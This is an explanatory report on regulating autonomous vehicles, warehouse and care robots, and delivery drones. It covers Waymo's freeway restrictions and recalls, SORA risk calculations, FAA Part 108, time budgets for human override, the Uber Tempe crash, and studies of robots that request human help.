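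Waymo's cars have now driven more than 270 million miles, almost the 275 million that looked impractical in 2016. This does not complete the test, because those 275 million miles must include no deaths, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million. The rule also applies only if the car and the kinds of road stay the same, and Waymo has changed both. The EU's suggested limit of one death per 10 million hours would take even longer to demonstrate, because it requires 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour.

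Regulators can learn faster from events that are more common than deaths. California now collects data on hard braking, system failures and vehicles that get stuck. A European Commission study summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested two warning signs, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision, on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance did slightly better, ranking a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The recordings came from human drivers, however, and crashes involving automated cars may begin differently. For example, a car that fails to recognise a construction closure may enter it smoothly with plenty of space ahead.

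California has also narrowed one source of early warnings from testing. Companies used to report every "disengagement", meaning any time the automated mode switched off, but now report a takeover only when it follows a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. The department found that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, partly because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. A company could also improve its figures by telling test drivers to wait longer before stepping in.

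That removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove some of the errors that supervisors catch. If a test driver brakes because the car has misjudged a cyclist, the company has to decide whether the misjudgement counts as a system failure. With the full log, the company could replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

### When European machinery needs an outside assessor

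Warehouse and factory robots in Europe will come under the Machinery Regulation on 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) notes that recent changes to the EU AI Act's timetable do not postpone this date. The Regulation sets safety goals, and manufacturers usually show that they have met them by following detailed technical standards. Where those standards are unfinished, as they are for walking humanoids, the manufacturer has to supply more of its own reasoning to show that the machine meets the goals.

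The robot's use determines which standards apply. According to Le Fil Robotique, a humanoid on a production line may fall under different standards from the same humanoid in a service job. A buyer therefore has to decide where the robot will work, what it will do and which people will be around it before talking to a manufacturer about compliance.

The Regulation's rule that an outside body must assess safety functions that keep learning works out differently for three versions of the warehouse robot:

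- The robot learns faster routes, but a conventional scanner stops it when someone is near. The learning does not perform a safety function, so it does not trigger outside assessment.
- The robot's person-detector retrains itself on images from the warehouse. An outside body must assess the detector, because a mistake in what it learns could stop it from recognising people.
- The maker trains the person-detector in a laboratory and then freezes it. This case is less clear, because the detector came from machine learning but no longer evolves.

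The frozen detector can still miss a person who looks unlike anyone in its training images. A buyer might reasonably ask for an outside assessment even if the law does not require one.

An assessor cannot test future versions of a detector that keeps learning, so the safety case has to cover the learning process as well as the present detector. The maker could, for example, hold back each new version until it passed a fixed set of tests, and return to the previous version if it failed. The assessor would then check whether the tests were hard enough and whether the robot could bypass them.

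### Capability and permission

A robot that passes all its product tests still needs someone to decide whether it may do a particular job. Eide and Holt's ARC proposal separates a robot's capability, which is what it can do, from its permission, which is what it may do in a given place. In their example, a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin. The robot might be physically able to fetch it, but giving out medicine is outside its permission, so it should refuse gently, alert a nurse and record the request.

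ARC has three layers. First, an AI laboratory or a group of testers checks whether the model that controls the robot respects physical limits. An independent body then examines the complete robot and scores it on eight abilities, including planning, correcting its own errors and recognising when it should not act. Finally, the site's operator and a named responsible person grant or refuse permission for the robot to operate.

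Eide and Holt describe an imaginary robot that delivers meals in a care home. It averages 857 out of 1,000 and scores 920 for respecting safety limits, but it scores only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the example's minimum of 750. The robot therefore gets a conditional result and starts work under supervision. A reviewer who saw only the average might have let it work alone.

Separate scores are a sensible safeguard, but Eide and Holt have not finished specifying how assessors would build or score the tests. Until they do, nobody can tell whether the difference between scores of 720 and 750 is more than chance. The first layer may also be hard to pass. Eide and Holt propose that a model must violate its physical limits in fewer than 15% of relevant tests before a robot can start even supervised work near residents. Every major model in the ASIMOV-2.0 results described earlier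 would have failed this requirement, although a newer version of the tests has since appeared.

The third layer is probably the weakest. The operator knows the building and its residents best, but has usually chosen the robot and may save money by using it. ARC allows an outside authority to oversee the decision but does not require one. In a care home, where residents may be unable to judge the risk or to leave, a reviewer with no stake in the purchase should at least countersign the permission.

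### When a change calls for a new review

A safety case helps reviewers work out which evidence still holds after a change. If the warehouse robot gets new detection software, its maker has to repeat the detection trials, but the braking results may still hold. Heavier crates would put the braking results in doubt. Moving to a warehouse with narrower aisles doesn't affect either set of test results, but it casts doubt on the assumption about what the scanner can see. A new task may require a new claim. For example, if the robot starts carrying tall stacks of glass, stopping quickly could itself injure someone.

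A driverless testing permit in California lasts two years. A company that wants to change the operating conditions of its tests must apply for a modification and submit operating data, and approval starts a new two-year period. In Europe, the 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles requires an identifier for the approved software. The vehicle's recorder must also show which version was running at each event, so that investigators can tell the records of old and new versions apart.

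The Machinery Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a warehouse owner who installs faster motors could have to assess the robot again. A software update that the manufacturer planned from the start is not a substantial modification, so the original assessment needs to cover it.

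Car makers may update their software many times a year, and requiring full approval each time could delay urgent repairs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed auditing how a company develops, tests and releases its AI instead of re-approving every model update. This would be quicker, but a company with good procedures can still release a bad update to all its vehicles at once. As a compromise, the authority and the company could agree in advance which changes the company may make, which tests each change must pass and how many vehicles receive it first. Any other change would go back to the authority.

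*ARC-2* (2026), Eide and Holt's follow-up to their first proposal, recommends a similar agreement for AI models that keep changing. It treats the original approval as a region of acceptable behaviour and conditions, *B*, and compares the robot's present state, *S*(*t*), with that region. The distance between them, Δ(*t*) = *d*(*S*(*t*), *B*), is zero while the robot stays within the region. A distance beyond an agreed margin triggers a response, such as narrower permission or a new evaluation. Eide and Holt concede that nobody can calculate this distance as a single number. In practice, the operator would monitor several substitutes, such as software versions, sensor logs and the rate of failed tasks, and the permission would have to state which readings trigger a review.

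Their treatment of failures is more immediately useful. They base a robot's permissions on its worst confirmed result, because a robot that usually scores 0.85 out of 1 but once fell to 0.20 may be more dangerous than one that always scores 0.60. They set aside a single bad reading until a repeat or a check of the measurement confirms it, since the reading might come from a faulty sensor and a robot that could never recover from one would eventually lose all its permissions. A confirmed failure leads to a new evaluation, which must include the situation in which the robot failed. The robot must respond at once to collisions, excessive force and sudden departures from the approved area, without waiting for confirmation.

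A robot may also need a new review even if its software and task stay the same. In *ARC-2*, gradual changes in the surroundings lead to recertification or a revised ODD, because the old evidence may no longer apply. For example, if the warehouse adds a night shift, the maker has to show that the scanner detects people in dim light, or the operator has to keep the robot out of the aisles at night.

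## Where and under what conditions may it operate?

A rule that keeps the warehouse robot out of the aisles at night needs a way to detect night, such as a clock or a light sensor. On a dark winter afternoon with half the lamps off, a clock would allow the robot in but a light sensor would not. The sensor is the better choice because the concern was that the scanner might miss people in dim light. The rule should state the light level, in lux (the unit of illumination), below which the robot must stay out.

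An ODD is a list of such limits. The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) sorts them into scenery, such as roads and slopes, environmental conditions, such as rain and light, and dynamic elements, such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed. Reviewers can check a limit if two people with the same instruments would agree on whether the machine is inside it. For the grocery robot, a maker might write the following, with numbers that its own tests would have to justify:

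| Condition | Vague limit | Measurable limit | How the robot detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Residential streets | Mapped pavements in two districts, at least 1.5 metres wide | Satellite positioning, checked against camera images |
| Surface | Firm, even ground | Slopes below 10%, kerbs below 8 centimetres | Tilt sensor and depth camera |
| Speed | Walking pace | 1.5 metres a second, or 0.8 within 2 metres of a person | Wheel sensors and person-detector |
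| Weather | Good weather | Rain below 2.5 millimetres an hour, gusts below 12 metres a second, air above 3°C | Nearby weather station and onboard thermometer |
| Light | Daylight | At least 100 lux at the camera | Light sensor |
| People | Quiet streets | No more than five people within 10 metres, and no school streets at opening or closing time | Person-detector, map and clock |
| Connectivity | Good signal | A reply from the control centre at least every 2 seconds | Timed test messages |

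### Turning "good weather" into numbers

"Good weather" covers several separate conditions. Rain obscures the grocery robot's cameras, gusts can tip it over, and ice lengthens its stopping distance. For each one, the maker has to find the value at which the robot starts to perform badly and set the limit some way short of it. If the cameras detected every person in rain of 4 millimetres an hour but missed some at 5, a limit of 2.5 would leave room for an inaccurate gauge or a sudden downpour.

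Waymo's first permit for driverless testing in California used looser terms. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the cars could drive day and night on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles an hour, and Waymo had equipped them for fog and light rain. But fog varies in density. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour needs about 100 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If fog cut its detection range to 80 metres, it would have to slow to about 58 miles an hour to stop within that distance. A more useful limit would tie the car's speed to how far its sensors can detect at that moment.

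Limits on location are the easiest to write down. A map held by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) marks the parts of Northern California where the DMV approved Waymo's service, including an expansion on 21 November 2025. The map shows which roads a car may use, but not whether a crew has closed a lane that day.

### How a machine detects that it is leaving its limits

A machine can check some limits before it sets off, using a map, a clock or a forecast, but it has to check others by measuring conditions as it goes. It can also monitor its own performance for signs of trouble, such as wheels that slip or cameras that suddenly detect objects only at short range.

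A robot often needs a warning before it reaches a limit. If the grocery robot is 400 metres from its depot when the rain becomes too heavy, it will spend about four and a half minutes travelling home outside its ODD. The maker could add a warning threshold of 1.5 millimetres an hour, at which the robot turns back, and require ten minutes of lighter rain before it sets out again, so that a shower hovering around the threshold doesn't send it back and forth.

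Some limits depend on conditions the robot cannot detect. A maker might exclude black ice, but a robot that cannot measure grip would detect the ice only by sliding on it. The exclusion would protect the maker in a dispute without making pedestrians any safer. The 3°C temperature limit in the table is a substitute that the robot can follow, although it keeps the robot indoors on many cold, dry days when the pavement is safe. For every line in an ODD, a reviewer should ask what measurement would reveal a breach, how often that measurement fails, and what the machine does next.

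A machine can detect a danger and still carry on. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. That day Waymo narrowed the cars' "approved scope of operation", using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Because the cars could not reliably respond to a flood when they met one, Waymo instead restricted in advance where and when they could drive.

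### SORA, step by step

Drone regulators have gone further than most in using calculations to set operating limits. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for flights that are too risky for standard rules but do not need the full certification of an airliner. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed SORA and published version 2.5 in 2024, which the European Union adopted in 2025.

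Suppose an operator wants to deliver parcels over a town with up to 2,000 people per square kilometre. The drone is 1.8 metres across, flies at 20 metres a second and cruises 60 metres above the ground.

The operator first describes the flight and the space it needs. The *flight geography* is the space where the operator plans to keep the drone. The *contingency volume* surrounds it, and the drone may stray there while it or its crew corrects a problem. These two make up the operational volume. The *ground risk buffer* lies beyond that and is the strip where the drone might come down if the correction fails. This drone has a parachute, which opens after one second and lowers it at 5 metres a second. The operator will fly in winds of up to 8 metres a second, and the contingency volume reaches 80 metres above the ground.

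| Zone | Calculation | Width on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | Planned corridor | 10 metres |
| Contingency volume | 7 metres of position and map error, 20 metres in one second of reaction, 40 metres of braking | 67 metres |
| Ground risk buffer | 20 metres before the parachute opens, then 16 seconds of drift at 8 metres a second | 148 metres |

The full strip is 450 metres wide, although the planned corridor is only 20 metres wide. Without the parachute, the operator could start from a simple rule that sets the buffer equal to the drone's flight height, which is 80 metres. The parachute softens the impact but nearly doubles the buffer. A wind limit of 4 metres a second would cut the buffer to 84 metres, so the choice of wind limit partly determines how many people live within the strip.

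The next step is to determine the *ground risk class*, which starts at 6 for this flight. The class depends on the drone's size and speed and on the highest population density in the strip. For a drone up to 3 metres across and no faster than 35 metres a second, the class is 5 over areas with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, 6 below 5,000 and 7 below 50,000.

The operator can then claim reductions. If most people in the strip are usually indoors, under roofs that a drone of this size would not break through, the class falls by one. A parachute backed by test evidence lowers it by one more, to 4. Because the density bands rise by factors of ten, each reduction implies that the measure removes about nine-tenths of the risk. A reviewer can test this by considering, for example, a warm Saturday, when far more than a tenth of the town may be outdoors.

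The *air risk class* comes next and runs from a (hardly any chance of meeting a crewed aircraft) to d. Low flights over a town in uncontrolled airspace start at c. If the operator shows that few aircraft use this corridor, the authority may accept b. The drone still needs a way to detect and avoid the remaining traffic, but the equipment requirements are less demanding.

Ground and air risk together determine the *specific assurance and integrity level* (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. Ground risk class 4 and air risk class b give SAIL III. If the air risk had stayed at c, the result would be SAIL IV. SORA associates SAIL III with losing control of the operation no more than once in 1,000 flight hours, and SAIL IV with no more than once in 10,000. As with the grocery robot, demonstrating these rates by operation alone would take about 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control for SAIL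 III and 30,000 for SAIL IV.

The operator must also show that the drone will not fly off into neighbouring areas. For this flight, the authority looks at everything within 5 kilometres, and a packed stadium in that area would require stronger containment. Finally, the SAIL determines how much evidence the operator must supply for 17 safety objectives, which cover crew training, maintenance and design, among other things. One objective requires the environmental conditions for the flight to be "defined, measurable and adhered to", the same test that the grocery robot's weather limit had to pass.

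SORA sets out each step of the reasoning, so an authority can disagree with one step without rejecting the whole application. However, small differences in the inputs can move a flight into a different risk class. If the wide buffer took in one block of flats with 6,000 people per square kilometre, the initial ground risk class would be 7 and the final class 5, which would mean SAIL IV and a tenfold increase in the required reliability. An operator therefore has good reason to choose a population map that leaves the block out, so the reviewer should check which map the operator used and whether that map counts people who are in the area only by day.

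### The American proposal for drones out of sight

In the United States, a drone operator normally has to keep the aircraft in sight. Flying farther requires a case-by-case waiver or exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In August 2025, the FAA proposed standing rules, Part 108, for drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) and flying no higher than 400 feet. The proposal was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, so the final requirements may differ.

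Under the proposal, operators with smaller fleets could apply for a permit. A delivery permit would cover up to 100 active drones of no more than 55 pounds each, while a surveying permit would cover 25 drones of up to 110 pounds. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which brings more FAA oversight and requires a safety management system. For both permits and certificates, the FAA would have to approve the area where the drones fly, and the operator would have to state its boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights and what the drones do when they lose their connection. Flights over more densely populated areas would face tighter conditions.

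The fleet cap limits the damage from a shared fault, such as a bad update, to 100 aircraft, but it does not make any single drone safer. A company could also exceed the cap by obtaining a certificate.

Each operator would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for the safety and security of all its flights. Flight coordinators would monitor the flights and intervene where the drone's design allows it. Neither would need a pilot's licence, because software flies the drones, but both would have to pass a government security check.

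Under the proposal, companies would not have to argue for each operation from scratch, as they do with waivers. Manufacturers would declare that a drone meets accepted industry standards instead of putting it through the certification required of ordinary aircraft. This would make decisions faster and more predictable. But much of the judgement would then be made when the standards are written, and an error in them would affect every drone that relied on them.

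Pilots' groups, including the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and the National Agricultural Aviation Association, object most strongly to the right-of-way rules. In much of the low-level airspace, drones would have to give way only to aircraft that broadcast their position. Crop-dusting planes also fly low, and some crewed aircraft carry no transmitter. The FAA's approach is consistent with the principle that a limit must be detectable, since a drone without suitable sensors cannot avoid an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. But it shifts the burden to the pilot, who would have to buy a transmitter or look out for a small drone that is very hard to spot. Requiring drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast would protect those pilots better but cost drone operators more.

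Some small drone businesses object for a different reason. A single pilot who now inspects power lines under a waiver might have to take on the paperwork of a company with named supervisors. The proposal would also restrict where manufacturers can build the drones, which would shut out the Chinese models that many of these businesses fly.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

California's DMV can also use permit conditions to limit a driverless fleet's size, where and how fast it drives, or the weather it operates in, without closing the whole service. A background paper by the California State Assembly (2026) lists the department's new enforcement tools among the main changes in the April 2026 rules. Companies that ignore a temporary no-entry zone declared by emergency officials may also face restrictions or suspension, according to Sierra Daily News. Waymo's freeway service became a test of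 these powers within months.

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed freeway areas | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of planned closures |
| 18 May | Seven in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
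| 9 November | Three | The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November |

The causes differed between Phoenix and the Bay Area. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also filed by Waymo. A list of planned closures can help prevent this, because the company can mark the ramps as closed before any car arrives. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second fault resembles the flood case, in which a car detected the problem but responded wrongly.

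The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had already entered. It began installing the software on 16 June. Waymo says it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last vehicle had the update. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July, but that may refer to passenger rides.

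Waymo said its 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that three days after the update, three more cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

The attempt to pass the Highway Patrol also took place on 6 November, on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, driving slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. According to Rivers, the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A traffic break has no cones and no fixed location, so a map could not have shown it. The car had to infer from the officers' driving that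 it should stay behind them.

The DMV's 11 November restriction applied to both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for commercial service and one for testing. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that the imminent hazard was cars repeatedly entering zones where people were working. Waymo's voluntary pause outside California covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

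To return, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD. The DMV has set no date for its decision. On 19 November, Waymo filed two federal recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already finished the update for it. The other concerns closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

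### When the operator declares its own limits

Under the California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025), a company seeking a permit describes its own operational design domain (ODD) in the application. The department can question the description, but the company knows far more about what its cars can do. Waymo also had experience on California freeways, where its cars had driven for years before it offered public rides there, a spokesperson told Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

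Total miles were the wrong measure of readiness for this condition, since a car can drive many miles without meeting a closed lane. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, but the number of entries alone cannot show whether they were. Eight entries would be an 8% failure rate if the cars had met 100 closures in those weeks, and 0.08% if they had met 10,000. Before approving a condition as part of an ODD, an authority should ask how often the cars have met it and how often they handled it correctly.

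The same figures give a rough estimate of how long it would take to show that a repair works. Eight entries in the 37 days to 6 November is about one every four and a half days. If the entries were independent, the fleet would need 14 clean days of similar driving before anyone could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about 140 days to show a tenfold improvement. But three cars entered the same closure, so the entries are hardly independent and the real periods would be longer. Waymo could shorten them by sending cars with specialists at the wheel to as many closures as possible and staging others on a test track. If the cars met 300 varied closures without one wrong attempt, counting those the specialist corrected, the failure rate would probably be below 1%.

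An earlier repair has raised similar doubts. Federal investigators are examining whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix. An authority that restores a permission because a company has updated its software is relying on the company's prediction that the update will work. It could instead restore the permission in stages, starting with a few cars on one stretch of freeway where the road agency shares its closure schedule. It would widen the permission only after the cars had encountered enough closures to test the update.

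For now, the cars stay off freeways whether or not any lanes are closed. This rules out many trips that would be safe, just as the grocery robot's temperature limit keeps it indoors on dry winter days. But the company can enforce the ban with a map, without relying on a car to recognise a row of cones.

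## Can a person take over in time?

A map can enforce Waymo's freeway ban without anyone reacting, but other safeguards depend on a person noticing a problem and stepping in. For example, Waymo's remote staff can help a car out of a construction zone only after it has driven in.

### Five kinds of override

Human override covers several arrangements, which differ in what the person has to know, what they may do and how long they have.

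| Kind of override | Information | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action beforehand | The proposed action and the scene around the machine | The machine does nothing without a yes | As long as the machine can safely wait |
| Supervising with a veto | A live view, and a good idea of what the machine will do next | To stop or change an action under way | The seconds before the action does harm |
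| Remote assistance | The machine's question and enough images to answer it | To advise or permit, while the machine controls its own motion | Seconds to minutes, with the machine waiting |
| Remote driving | Continuous, up-to-date video in all relevant directions | Direct control of steering and brakes | A fraction of a second, over and over |
| Manual takeover on the spot | A view of the surroundings, and whether the software is still in control | Full control, which the software cannot refuse | Often a second or two |

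If the grocery robot waits behind the parked van until a supervisor approves its detour, the supervisor can take a minute to decide. If the supervisor can only veto the detour after the robot has rolled off the kerb, they have to act before the next car arrives.

Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Waymo's staff answer questions from the cars, which can reject the advice. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some American staff can also prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, though Waymo said they had done so only in training. Tesla's staff may take control and drive at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A permit that mentions only "remote support" could cover either arrangement, so permits should specify what the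 staff may do and at what speed.

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish describe six conditions for human control of military AI. A person needs freedom to choose, the power to change what the system does, enough time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. They warn of "nominal" control, in which someone appears to be in charge but lacks the time, knowledge or power to affect the outcome.

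*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research, and separates those about sharing information from those about human authority. A supplier could meet every information-sharing requirement with an excellent video feed and still give the operator no way to stop the robot.

### The time budget

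An override prevents harm only if five delays fit into the time available:

detection + alert + human understanding + command delay + machine response < time before harm

A braking machine covers less ground with each second, so the budget is easier to work out in metres. The table compares the warehouse robot at 1.5 metres a second with a car at 30 metres a second (67 mph), each with a remote supervisor.

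| Step | Time | Robot travels | Car travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine detects the hazard | 0.2 seconds | 0.3 metres | 6 metres |
| The alert and video reach the person | 0.25 seconds | 0.4 metres | 7.5 metres |
| The person understands and decides | 2 seconds | 3 metres | 60 metres |
| The command reaches the machine | 0.25 seconds | 0.4 metres | 7.5 metres |
| The machine brakes to a stop | 1.5 seconds (robot), 6 seconds (car) | 1.1 metres | 90 metres |
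| Total | 4.2 seconds (robot), 8.7 seconds (car) | 5.2 metres | 171 metres |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way communication delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for its assistants abroad. The quarter-second delays match the second figure. The two seconds allowed for the person is an assumption that suits someone already watching the right screen.

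The warehouse robot's scanner detects people 5 metres away. Even if the robot were moving at walking pace, a remote supervisor would stop it slightly too late to avoid hitting someone standing still. If the person were walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second, the scanner would have to detect them from about 12 metres away.

A remote supervisor is much less able to stop the car in time. If the car's sensors detected a stalled lorry 100 metres ahead, the car would travel 81 metres before the supervisor's command took effect, and it would hit the lorry at about 27 metres a second. If the car braked as soon as it detected the lorry, it would stop 4 metres short. Emergency braking therefore has to be automatic at this speed, and remote staff can help only with decisions that the car can safely wait for.

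Senator Markey's office pays particular attention to communication delays. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. In the budget above, the person takes four times as long as the signal's round trip. Halving the network delay would reduce the distance the car travels by 7.5 metres, whereas a supervisor who needed ten seconds to look up and understand the scene would add 240 metres.

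A collision in Santa Monica illustrates how little a remote assistant can do in an emergency. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an assistant in Michigan helped after the impact by calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

Gao and colleagues conclude that if a handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe way to wait. A reviewer should ask for this before asking how quickly staff respond.

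### Why supervisors miss the moment

The budget also depends on the supervisor being attentive. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this is hard to ensure. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate, including rescuing the system when it fails. Operators who rarely do the job by hand lose their skill at it, then need that skill in the most difficult situations.

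Bainbridge also drew on Norman Mackworth's research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. This research suggested that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

Better automation can make both problems worse, because a supervisor who corrects a robot once a month does not stay as alert or as practiced as one who corrects it every ten minutes. The grocery robot's supervisor usually catches nine out of ten dangerous errors. If that fell to seven on a long, quiet shift, three would get through instead of one, and the rate of harm would triple with no change in the robot.

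### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In its final report, the NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

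| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects the pedestrian. It classifies her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicts her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent and that its braking cannot prevent it. Its design relies on the operator to take control |
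| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The car was approaching at 45 mph and was more than 100 metres away when it detected the pedestrian. A driver who took two seconds to react and then braked at 5 metres per second squared would have needed about 80 metres to stop. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was little more than 20 metres away and would reach the pedestrian before most people could respond, so an operator left to handle the emergency at that point had little practical control.

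The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. It also found that Uber had removed several safeguards. The company had deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, and its software would not brake hard just to soften a crash it could not avoid. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in its test cars. It could have checked recordings of its operators' behaviour but rarely did. On this trip, the camera showed the operator looking away for long periods well before the crash.

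After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attentiveness in real time. If each of two operators missed one hazard in ten, and their lapses were independent, they would both miss the same hazard one time in a hundred. The actual benefit is likely to be smaller, because an uneventful drive can dull both people's attention at once.

### Machines that ask for help

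People don't have to watch a machine constantly if it alerts them when it needs help. Gao and colleagues describe a study, *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), that tested this approach with ten people. Each participant supervised three simulated robots that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. With one method, participants watched all three robots continuously and decided when to step in. With the other three methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot alerted them that it needed help.

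| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed by the three robots | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant watching | 10.6 | 5.1 | Not applicable |
| SafeDAgger (robots ask) | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger (robots ask) | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger (robots ask) | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger compares the actions that several versions of the control software would choose. The robot requests help if those actions differ widely, because the situation is probably unfamiliar, or if it estimates a high risk of failing the task. Robots using this method completed almost twice as many tasks as robots that people watched constantly, with fewer interventions. SafeDAgger's robots requested help much more often and completed the fewest tasks, so the benefit depends on requesting help at the right moments.

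The study was small and took place in simulation, where a mistake could not injure anyone. Gao and colleagues also point out that ThriftyDAgger estimates the risk of failing the task, not of causing physical harm. A robot could be about to complete its task while its arm swung towards someone's head.

ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds from past experience so that requests for human help stay within a chosen limit on human attention. This works while conditions resemble the past, but on a very unusual day many robots could cross their thresholds at once.

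A more recent experiment used a real robot. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot as it explored outdoors, while they also checked objects it had detected. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it followed simple rules, such as sending an alert if it had barely moved for 12 seconds. In the third, it used software trained on earlier sessions to predict when help would probably be useful.

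The learned alerts worked better than the simple rules. Alerts fell from 17.0 to 10.7 per session, and the share that led to useful help rose from 47% to 63%. The robot explored 678 square metres with the learned alerts, compared with 596 under the simple rules and 569 without alerts. Participants also reported the lowest workload with the learned alerts. The average time between an alert and the robot's recovery fell from 14.0 to 11.0 seconds, but that difference could be due to chance.

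Eleven seconds is acceptable for a robot stuck behind a rock, but a car at 30 metres a second would travel 330 metres in that time. The software also learned to make exploration more efficient, so its success is weak evidence that it would ask for help before hurting someone.

Supervisors seem to prefer that a robot ask for help explicitly, as most of the 27 participants did in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). Experienced operators appeared more ready to step in without being asked, but the difference between experience levels was not statistically significant. A company that hires novices should not rely on them to notice problems the robot does not report.

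Even a timely request for human help fails if the person gives the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

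The car could have waited longer, so lack of time does not seem to explain the mistake. Investigators had not established a cause when the NTSB published its preliminary account in March. Senator Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. The incident shows at least that a car can act on a wrong answer even when its query was sensible.

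### How many machines can one person look after?

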